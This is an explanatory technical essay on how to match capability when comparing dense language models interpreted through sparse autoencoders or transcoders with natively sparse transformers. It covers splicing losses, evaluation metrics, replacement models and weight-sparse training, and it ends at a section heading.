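# Matching capability when comparing dense language models read through sparse autoencoders with natively sparse language models

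## What are the two kinds of model, and why must they be matched before they are compared?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers of the same design. Engineers choose the design and the training data, and training sets the model's weights, often many billions of numbers. Nobody can simply read from these weights how the model arrives at a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by studying the model's internals.

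Researchers have two ways to get a language model with parts they can understand. They can start with a *dense model*, an ordinary transformer in which almost all weights are nonzero and nothing limits how many units are active. After training it, they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to rewrite its internal activity as a sum of a few recognisable features. Or they can train a *natively sparse model*, in which training itself forces most weights or most activations to zero, and read its own units directly. An SAE's rewriting is inexact, so a dense model that runs on the rewritten activity predicts text less well. A natively sparse model predicts text less well than a dense model trained with the same compute. The *interpretability tax* is the capability lost, or the extra compute needed to recover it.

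Published experiments rarely compare dense models read through sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with natively sparse models, though this comparison is needed to learn which approach gives more understanding for a given loss of capability. Most compare a natively sparse model with the raw neurons of a dense model, without an SAE.

### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure of a language model's quality is next-token cross-entropy, or simply its loss. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ it is

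$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Lower is better, and a model that put all its probability on the right token every time would score zero. Perplexity is $e^L$. A loss of 3.0 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the uncertainty of a fair draw among 20 tokens, and 3.2 nats to about 24.5.

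*Pretraining loss* here means the loss on held-out text of the kind the model trained on. Two models' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and the models share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Each token position in a transformer carries a vector of $d$ numbers, the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard account of how it changes. Layer $\ell$ contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the stream. Leaving out normalisation,

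$$h'_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell=h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2 .$$

The entries of $\sigma(W_1h+b_1)$ are the *MLP neurons*. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is a natural unit to inspect. No such operation singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a meaningful direction there may lie at any angle to them.

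Researchers often found that neurons were *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron was active in several unrelated contexts. The leading explanation was the *superposition hypothesis*, that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, and the interference between them stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, searching for sparse combinations of directions should recover the features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, ran this search on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it and predict its activity on new text from that description, then correlating the predictions with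 the real activity. SAE features in the residual stream scored well above the stream's own coordinates in early layers, but the advantage was minimal in the final layer.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and recent work has challenged it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the MLP neurons of ordinary models are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel's author because it promotes the token "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already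 Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons. In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, predictable units that admit concise descriptions. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

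If the revisionists are even partly right, a dense model's raw neurons are a stronger baseline for comparison with a natively sparse model than they seemed in 2023. They still cannot substitute for an SAE, because its features are different units and using it has a drawback that using raw neurons does not.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a dense model

The version most useful for matching is the TopK autoencoder of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It takes a residual-stream vector $x\in\mathbb{R}^d$ and computes

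$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}} .$$

The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives each of $n$ features a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ holds one direction in $\mathbb{R}^d$ for each feature, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the $k$ kept features' directions, weighted by their scores, plus a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$. The dictionary has many more features than the space has dimensions. Gao et al. trained dictionaries of 32,768 features and more for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

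Earlier SAEs, including those of Cunningham and colleagues, encouraged sparsity by penalizing the sum of the activations. This penalty shrinks every activation towards zero, and the number of active features depends on training. TopK fixes that number in advance, so an experimenter can set it to the same value for two models.

An SAE on its own reads the dense model's activations without affecting the model's output. *Splicing* replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at the chosen layer during the forward pass, so the later layers run without whatever the reconstruction missed. The *spliced loss increase* is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, in nats per token.

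A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE and has the same kind of sparse hidden layer, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore gives a sparse approximation of the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes a vector the model has already computed. Researchers can also insert a transcoder into the model in place of the MLP.

### Two ways for a model to be natively sparse

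A *weight-sparse* model has few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, built such models by zeroing all but the largest entries of every weight matrix after each training step. They started from a dense network and kept fewer entries as training went on. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron in these models connects to only a handful of the residual stream's coordinates, rather than all of them as in a dense model, so a person can follow the connections by hand.

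An *activation-sparse* model has few units active on each token. This limits how many units a reader must look at for a given token, but not how many connections each unit has. The softmax linear unit, an early attempt, lets strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. The problem, according to Barez and colleagues, was that the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts at low strength, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again. A model can also be sparse in both connections and activations, as the weight-sparse transformers of 2025 are. They allow only about 1 in 4 activations to be nonzero, which is still much less sparse than an SAE that keeps a few dozen features out of tens of thousands.

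Papers write $L_0$ for a count of nonzero entries for both SAEs and weight-sparse transformers, but the two counts are unrelated. An $L_0$ of 32 for an SAE means that 32 features are active on a token. For a weight-sparse transformer, $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights, which can run to millions.

Developers also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, but these models do not count as weight-sparse here. Such a model contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token through a few of them. Most weights are unused for any one token, but almost all of them are nonzero, and each expert is an ordinary dense MLP. Gao and colleagues therefore class these models as weight-dense. The design saves computation, but it does not reduce the number of connections to trace for each neuron in an expert.

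### Why a weaker model can look more interpretable

One model of Python code might have learned little more than that an opening quotation mark needs a closing one, while another also tracks variable types and the depth of nested brackets. An SAE of a given size will probably describe the first model more completely, and the descriptions may well be simpler. That would not be evidence that the first model's computations are cleaner, because there is less in it to describe. Any training method that weakens a model can make it easier to describe in this way, and sparse training does weaken models.

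The best direct evidence comes from 2024 experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on a series of increasingly large models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, holding $k$ at 32. Larger models needed autoencoders with more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the number of features grew. If every autoencoder had had the same number of features, reconstruction would therefore have been best on the weakest model.

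This supports the worry but doesn't prove it, because larger models normally have wider residual streams, and part of the extra error may come from having more coordinates to reconstruct. Reconstruction error is also a poor proxy for understanding. The same paper notes that an unlimited dictionary with a single active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure.

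Scores meant to measure interpretability have a similar weakness. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses experiments that trained SAEs on language models with randomised weights. These models have almost no capability, yet in several settings their features received aggregate scores similar to those from trained models.

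For natively sparse models, the confound is built into the method. When Gao and colleagues (2025) cut the number of nonzero weights and kept the total number of weights fixed, the models became easier to interpret, but their loss rose. Some of the gain in interpretability could be a by-product of the lower capability. When they instead held the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model larger, both interpretability and capability improved. The relation between the two depends on how the model is varied, so no standard correction will remove the confound afterwards. The comparison has to either hold capability equal or trace each model family's *capability-interpretability frontier*, the best interpretability score it reaches at each level of capability.

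### What to hold equal

There are three candidates for what to match. Matching on pretraining compute shows what each method delivers for the same training budget, but it does little to remove the capability confound. Weight-sparse models currently need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models of comparable capability, so matching on compute pairs a strong dense model with a much weaker sparse one.

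The two models can be matched directly on pretraining loss. A *loss-matched pair* is two models with the same held-out loss on the same data and tokenizer. Because this loss is an average, the models may still differ in which tokens they predict well. For example, one may do better on brackets and indentation and the other on variable names.

The third choice is to match downstream capability, measured by scores on tasks such as answering questions or completing programs. This is closest to what people want a model for, but it is the hardest measure to use at the size of today's weight-sparse models. Small models score near chance on many standard benchmarks, and two models that both fail a test can still differ in capability.

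### Intact or spliced

For two of these measures, loss and downstream score, a dense model with an SAE has two values, one for the *intact* model that people deploy and one for the *spliced* model that the SAE explains. Matching on either measure therefore also requires choosing which value to use.

The original activation is $x=\hat{x}+e$, where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $e$ is the reconstruction error. The later layers of the intact model receive both parts, but the SAE's features account only for $\hat{x}$. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a researcher who edits the features from $z$ to $z'$ and inserts the new reconstruction also deletes $e$, so the measured effect mixes the edit with the damage from removing $e$. Adding only the decoded change, $x'=x+W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z'-z)$, preserves $e$. The model then behaves as it does in deployment, but $e$ still affects its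 computation and remains unexplained.

Transcoders have the same problem. Barez and colleagues describe a replacement model that replaces every MLP with transcoders spanning several layers. It reproduces the original exactly on a given prompt when it includes error corrections and uses the attention patterns and normalisation from the original run. With full replacement, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts in one test of an 18-layer model.

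The choice between the intact and spliced models can reverse a ranking. We can illustrate this with three invented systems, assuming that a model is more interpretable if its *circuit* for a task (the part of the model that is enough to perform it) has fewer units.

| System (invented figures) | Intact loss (nats) | Spliced loss (nats) | Units per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model with SAE | 3.20 | 3.40 | 35 |
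| Large dense model with SAE | 3.00 | 3.20 | 60 |
| Natively sparse model | 3.20 | nothing to splice | 45 |

Two researchers with the same three systems and the same measurements can reach opposite conclusions if they match the models differently. One matches on intact loss, pairs the sparse model with the small dense model, and concludes that the SAE gives the simpler account, using 35 units to the sparse model's 45. The other matches on spliced loss, pairs the sparse model with the large dense model, and concludes that the sparse model gives the simpler account, using 45 units to the SAE's 60.

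The two researchers chose different dense partners only because splicing in the SAE raises the dense model's loss, and which of them is right depends on the claim. Someone who plans to deploy the dense model and use the SAE as a partial monitor can fairly quote the intact loss, since users get that performance, as long as the error term is reported as a gap in the explanation. Someone who claims to understand a model with a given loss should quote the spliced loss, because the features alone achieve no better. The natively sparse model has a single loss because the units in the explanation are the ones that run, although cutting a circuit out of it also introduces an approximation.

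## What does splicing a sparse autoencoder cost a dense model?

Any comparison with a natively sparse model has to include the loss that splicing adds to the dense model. Most published figures for this loss come from one SAE at one layer, but a natively sparse model is sparse in every layer. Splicing SAEs into every layer at once adds much more loss, and the amount depends heavily on how the experimenter does it.

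### Two measures of the damage

Write $p$ for the intact model's probabilities and $\tilde p$ for the spliced model's. The spliced loss increase is

$$\Delta L=\tilde L-L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\tilde p(x_t\mid x_{<t})},$$

where $L$ and $\tilde L$ are the two losses on the same text and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$. An increase of 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 11%. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, use it as their main measure of an SAE's fidelity, under the name delta LM loss.

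$\Delta L$ depends only on the token that actually came next. If splicing makes the model better on some tokens and worse on others, the changes partly cancel. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full predictions instead:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\ln\frac{p(v\mid x_{<t})}{\tilde p(v\mid x_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models make identical predictions. On text sampled from the intact model the two measures agree on average, but on human text they can come apart. An experiment by Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how far, although the edit was not a splice. They flattened a single direction in the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B, and the loss fell from 2.759 to 2.665 nats. Judged by $\Delta L$ the edit did no harm,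 yet the edited model no longer makes the original's predictions.

$\Delta L$ is the right measure for matching capability because adding it to the intact model's loss gives the spliced model's loss. KL is better for judging whether the spliced model still behaves like the original.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters

Many papers report neither number. They report the fraction of loss recovered,

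$$R=\frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}}-\tilde L}{L_{\mathrm{zero}}-L}=1-\frac{\Delta L}{L_{\mathrm{zero}}-L},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. An SAE that does no better than zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, so $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is very high, which makes the score's denominator large and gives almost any reconstruction a high score. The 16-million-feature autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2%. If zeroing raises the loss by 10 nats, to take a round figure, that score leaves an increase of 0.18 nats, or about 20% more perplexity. On the same assumption, a model with a loss 1 nat higher than the original's, and 2.7 times its perplexity, would still score 90%. Gao and colleagues give the 98.2% only in a footnote and prefer to measure how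 much pretraining compute would be needed to reach the spliced loss. For GPT-4, this was 10% of the original model's pretraining compute.

Leo Gao raised this objection online with the developers of the Gated SAE, another SAE design. Gao suggested that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, although it explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. The developers largely agreed. One preferred mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over the data, especially for the residual stream. Another said they had kept zero ablation mainly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. They also argued that the choice of ablation did not affect their own result, because they were comparing two kinds of SAE on the same model, and they added the raw losses to the revised paper. They were less keen on Gao's compute measure, since it also requires the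 losses of smaller models.

Their defence is sound for that purpose. With the model and the site fixed, $R$ falls steadily as $\Delta L$ rises, so the two measures rank SAEs in the same order. The defence does not apply to comparisons with a natively sparse model, which has no spliced activation to zero, or even to comparisons between two dense models, whose values of $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ will differ.

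Reconstruction scores can make an SAE look better than it is in the same way. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. In many models, *massive activations*, which are extremely large values on a few tokens and dimensions, put most of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions.

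### What one splice costs

Delisle and Tan also measured $\Delta L$ itself. They spliced an SAE with 64 active features into the middle of the residual stream, and the loss rose by about 0.08 to 0.24 nats across nine models. Their SAEs were small, with four features per residual-stream dimension, and were trained on 5 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope. Better-trained SAEs should increase the loss less.

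Splicing at an MLP's output seems to raise the loss less. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained SAEs on MLP outputs with 32 active features. Splicing them in raised the loss by 0.49% for Pythia-410M, 1.5% for Llama 3.2 1B and 1.6% for Gemma 2 2B. On a loss of 3 nats, 1.6% is about 0.05 nats.

This fits what Lieberum and colleagues found throughout Gemma Scope. SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, though all three left roughly the same share of variance unexplained. They attribute the difference to each sublayer adding only a small part of the residual stream. Even a large error in one sublayer's output is then a small error in what later layers receive, while an error in the stream affects everything downstream.

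Not every suite of SAEs shows this order. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and found that attention outputs recovered performance worst. They suggest that attention outputs depend more on relations between tokens, so errors there do more damage. Besides using a different model, they placed their attention SAEs after the sublayer's final linear map, whereas Lieberum and colleagues placed theirs before it. They describe their measure as the extent to which the model's original performance can be recovered. If they calculate this as a fraction of the performance lost when each site is ablated, the order could be partly an artefact, because removing one attention output does little harm and so leaves a small denominator. The ranking of sites may differ on a new model,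 so it needs to be measured there.

Sparsity also affects how well performance is recovered. He et al. found that SAEs with a target of 160 active features generally recovered performance better than those with a target of 80, although the variance explained barely changed. Larger dictionaries usually help too. When Gao et al. enlarged the dictionary while holding the number of active features fixed, KL and $\Delta L$ fell along with reconstruction error in a clean power law. But He et al.'s attention SAEs recovered performance less stably with 65,000 features than with 16,000.

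An experimenter can therefore reduce the loss that splicing adds by allowing more active features. This eventually defeats the purpose, because reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the dimension of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues found that explanations based on token patterns got worse well before that point. A spliced loss is meaningful for matching only when reported with the number of active features and the dictionary size.

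### From one layer to all of them

When SAEs are spliced in at several layers, the total loss of capability is not simply the sum of the losses from each splice alone. Each SAE was trained on activations from the unmodified model, so once an earlier splice changes the residual stream, later SAEs receive inputs unlike any they trained on, and their errors grow.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted several SAEs at once into Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Each SAE had 50 active features. The model's total loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven. One set of five raised it to almost 10, worse than predicting tokens from their overall frequencies alone. Fine-tuning later lowered the three-SAE version's loss to 2.45 nats. The intact model's loss was presumably no higher than that, so inserting three SAEs would have raised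 the loss by at least 1.1 nats, several times the typical increase from one.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied the problem more systematically on a transformer small enough that they could replace all its MLPs. The model has four layers, 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71 nats. They used two kinds of transcoder. A feature in a *per-layer transcoder* contributes only to the output of its own layer's MLP, whereas a feature in a *cross-layer transcoder* can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

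With several layers replaced, the experimenter has to decide what each transcoder receives as input. Bushnaq and colleagues tested three protocols:

- **Single-layer:** replace one MLP, leave the other three alone, and average the cost over the four layers.
- **Clean-input:** replace all four MLPs, but feed each transcoder the residual stream of the original model, which has to run alongside.
- **Error-propagating:** replace all four MLPs and let each transcoder receive the stream as the earlier replacements have left it.

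They trained transcoders under each protocol, using the KL divergence from the original model's predictions as the loss, then tested each one under the other protocols. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders.

| Protocol in training | Same protocol in testing (nats) | Different protocol in testing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four inserted together) |
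| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean-input) |

Changing the protocol made the damage 3 to 20 times as large. The change would have made little difference if each transcoder had learned what its MLP does. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the error-propagating transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes as well as to imitate the MLPs.

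A comparison with a natively sparse model should use the error-propagating figure, because the replacement runs on its own only in that test. The 0.18 nats from the clean-input protocol doesn't describe a standalone model, since the original has to keep supplying the correct activations. The relevant loss increase in this small model is therefore at least 0.32 nats, or 38% more perplexity, and the transcoders had to be trained specifically for the error-propagating test to reach it. The replacement also keeps the original dense attention layers, whereas the weight-sparse transformers described earlier have sparse attention weights too.

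Bushnaq and colleagues' method also covers attention. It splits each weight matrix into many rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and a second network predicts which of these pieces matter on each token. Replacing the MLPs this way raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all three protocols, although the best transcoders did better under the protocol they had trained for. When the researchers applied the method to all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers and kept only the pieces predicted to matter, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02 nats, depending on the cutoff, with about 205 pieces in use at each token position. (That increase is smaller than the one for MLPs alone, so the two evaluations must differ in some setting.) Although the method is not an SAE, this is the most complete measurement here of how much the loss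 rises when a dense model runs only on its explained parts. The explanation is still incomplete. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160.

### Replacement models and their error terms

The best-known attempt to replace every MLP in a larger model is Anthropic's 2025 work with cross-layer transcoders. Its *local replacement model* is the version with error corrections described earlier. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes these corrections for ordinary transcoders, where the researcher adds back the difference between each MLP's output and its transcoder's output as a fixed vector. Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation as well makes the model simple enough to trace how each feature influences the output.

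The error vectors are specific to one input, so the corrected model matches the original only on that input. Its spliced loss increase there is zero by construction, however poor the transcoders are. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the model works far worse without the error terms in the residual stream. The features in a traced circuit therefore still rely on error terms that nobody has explained.

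The uncorrected version is the fair one to compare with a natively sparse model. In Anthropic's test on an 18-layer model, the uncorrected version's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. That shows the degradation is large, but top-token agreement can't be converted into a loss increase in nats. A replacement can choose a different token with little increase in loss if the two were nearly tied, or choose the same token with far less confidence.

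Research on cross-layer transcoders often uses two other scores, replacement and completeness, which measure how much of a traced circuit runs through features rather than error terms. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, used them to test transcoders for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. With ten active features in every layer, the transcoders left 5–12% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. When Zhuo and colleagues pooled the budget of 360 features and let training distribute it across layers, the middle layers received more, the circuits became more complete, and the average unexplained variance fell from 27.6% to 27.1%. Replacement and completeness are useful for choosing between transcoders, but they cannot be used to match a transcoder to a natively sparse model by loss.

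### Making the splice cheaper

There are several ways to reduce the cost, and most of them change what the explanation is about.

The *skip transcoder* of Paulo and colleagues adds a linear path around the sparse features:

$$f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x+b_2 .$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ models the part of the MLP that is close to linear, so the features can model the rest. In Gemma 2 2B, patching in a skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.6% for an SAE on the MLP's output. In Pythia-160M, the increases were 0.73% for the skip transcoder, 1.10% for the SAE, and 1.23% for a transcoder without the skip path. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise reports that Gemma Scope's plain transcoders did worse than MLP-output SAEs in all six layers compared.

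The language model is unchanged, but the explanation now contains a dense matrix. Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so each skip path has about 5.3 million weights, all used on every token. The matrix accounts for some of what used to be reconstruction error, but nobody has explained it yet, and Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work. A linear map is easier to study than an arbitrary error, but a comparison that counts a natively sparse model's connections should also count the skip weights.

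Delisle and Tan's *bypass* leaves much less unexplained. They remove the one dominant direction from the activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the removed part back to the reconstruction. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs in three of their models used about 63 of their 64 active features on that direction. With the bypass, splicing did up to 44% less damage at the same number of sparse features. Only one number per token goes around the features, but deleting the dominant direction from Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. Anyone who uses the bypass should therefore list it as a separate part of the explanation.

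In **end-to-end training**, the SAE learns to minimise the KL divergence between the spliced model's predictions and the original's, and no longer has to reproduce the activation. This lowers the loss but takes longer, because every training step needs a pass through the language model. Chen and colleagues timed both methods on Gemma-2-2B with one SAE at layer 12. Ordinary training reached a spliced loss of 2.60 nats after 59 hours. End-to-end training reached the same loss in 37 hours and 2.57 nats after 243 hours.

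The dense model is again untouched, but the features may no longer describe it. The objective doesn't require them to represent what the layer represents, as long as the output is right. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their compensating transcoders this way. They also compared pairs of training runs that differed only in random seed, matching each feature with its closest counterpart in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with the ordinary objective and 0.44 for end-to-end ones (identical directions would score 1). They are unsure how much such agreement matters, since a network may have many equally valid decompositions. Still, a drop that large suggests that the lower loss comes partly from solutions the original model does not determine.

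Chen and colleagues take the opposite approach and adapt the language model to its SAE. They freeze both and add a small trainable correction to the weight matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A matrix $W$ that computed $Wx$ now computes

$$Wx+ABx,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with few parameters. Only $A$ and $B$ train, again to minimise the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the SAE. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested, 15 million tokens of training closed 30–55% of the gap in loss and left between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. On Gemma-2-2B, adaptation reached the 2.57 nats of the end-to-end SAE in 12 hours, though on Llama-3.2-1B end-to-end training eventually got lower. The gains were largest with several SAEs in place. The seven-SAE version of Llama-3.1-8B went from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

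Adding adapters changes the model. If the adapters sit only after the SAE, the features still come from the original model's activations, but later layers use them differently. Chen and colleagues got much of the benefit from adapting just the next layer, so the change can be quite local. With several SAEs and adapters throughout the model, the features come from altered activations, and a circuit found in the adapted model may not exist in the original.

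That is a serious problem for someone who wants to audit a model already in use, but much less of one for someone willing to deploy the adapted model with its SAEs permanently in place. The adapted model has a single loss, as a natively sparse model does, so the two can be compared on the same terms. It should be labeled as a model fine-tuned to be sparse at certain layers, and its score should not count as evidence that anyone understands the original model.

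### Pruned neurons against transcoders

All these repairs rest on the assumption that a dense model needs a learned dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested that assumption by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and setting the rest to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features and kept between 32 and 128 features per layer.

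On its own this works badly. In Gemma 3 4B the pruned MLPs had a high KL divergence, and their squared error was larger than the error from always guessing the average output. But pruning removes contributions that the later layers expect, and some of that damage is systematic. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore trained a linear map to correct each pruned output $y$:

$$\hat y=W_{\mathrm{recon}}\,y+b .$$

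The map starts as the identity and is trained for 10,000 steps to reduce both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence. With it, the pruned neurons achieved a lower KL divergence than transcoders across several model families, though their reconstruction error was still higher. Adding more trained terms reduced that error without improving the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

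The comparison was slightly uneven because the correction was trained partly on KL, the score on which the neurons did better, while the released transcoders received no such tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues' results show how much the training objective can matter. At the 10 to 100 active features per token that people use in practice, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, although the TopK transcoders did not.

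A second line of evidence does not depend on that tuning. Many transcoder features are copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the Gemma 3 models, about two-thirds of the way through the network, these *neuron features* made up between 58% and 83% of feature activations. They also accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder and the MLP it approximates. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two by their Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in the input changes the output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while the remaining features reached about 0.05.

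Transcoders keep an advantage on very specific patterns. When the researchers looked for a feature for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. Neuron features are also much rarer in early layers.

The correction alters the model in a way that is easy to follow, because the matrix $W_{\mathrm{recon}}$ is the same for every token and can be multiplied into the MLP's output weights. Each neuron still has a single output direction, though a slightly different one, and unlike a skip transcoder, the corrected model has no dense path around the features. The result is an activation-sparse model made from a dense one after training. Comparisons between natively sparse and dense models should include it alongside the transcoder or SAE, because a natively sparse model that beats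 only the transcoder may not have beaten the best available reading of the dense model.

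## What does a natively sparse model give up?

A natively sparse model trades performance for interpretability during training rather than afterwards. The loss is harder to measure because some of it comes from current chips and optimisers rather than from sparsity itself. The best-documented example is the weight-sparse transformer.

### How to train a weight-sparse transformer

Gao and colleagues start from a GPT-2-style transformer. Most of their experiments use 8 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and a context of 256 tokens. They train the models on Python code generated by two OpenAI models, using a tokenizer with a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens.

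Each training step applies AdamW, a standard optimiser, to every weight and then zeroes the smaller entries of each matrix:

$$W_{t+1}=\mathrm{Top}_{f_t}\big(\mathrm{AdamW}(W_t)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_{f}$ keeps the fraction $f$ of entries with the largest absolute values. The same fraction applies to every matrix, including the token embeddings. Over the first half of the $T$ training steps, it falls in a straight line from 1 to its target $f$:

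$$f_t=1-(1-f)\,\frac{2t}{T}\quad\text{for } t\le T/2,\qquad f_t=f\ \text{ afterwards.}$$

In the sparsest models, $f$ is about 1 in 1,000. A model of the size above with GPT-2's usual proportions has about 400 million weights, so about 400,000 of them would be nonzero at that value of $f$.

AdamW still updates zeroed weights, but the procedure resets them to zero after every step, so a weight returns only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. Gao and colleagues think their method could search the possible sets of connections more efficiently.

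Sparse training also needs adjustments to stay stable. The learning rate grows as $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights, so a thousandfold cut in nonzero weights raises it about 32-fold. The procedure is also designed to leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron with fewer is more likely to die, or become inactive on every input.

Two other design choices affect how to count the model's size. The limit of 1 in 4 nonzero activations applies inside attention and MLP layers and wherever they read from or write to the residual stream. The model also has one dense part, a table that adds a score for every possible next token given the current one. The table improves the loss, and it stores common pairs of tokens so the sparse weights don't need to memorise them. It is easy to interpret, but it has about 4.2 million entries, ten times the 400,000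 weights in the example above. Anyone reporting a count of nonzero weights should therefore state whether it includes the table.

### The frontier between capability and circuit size

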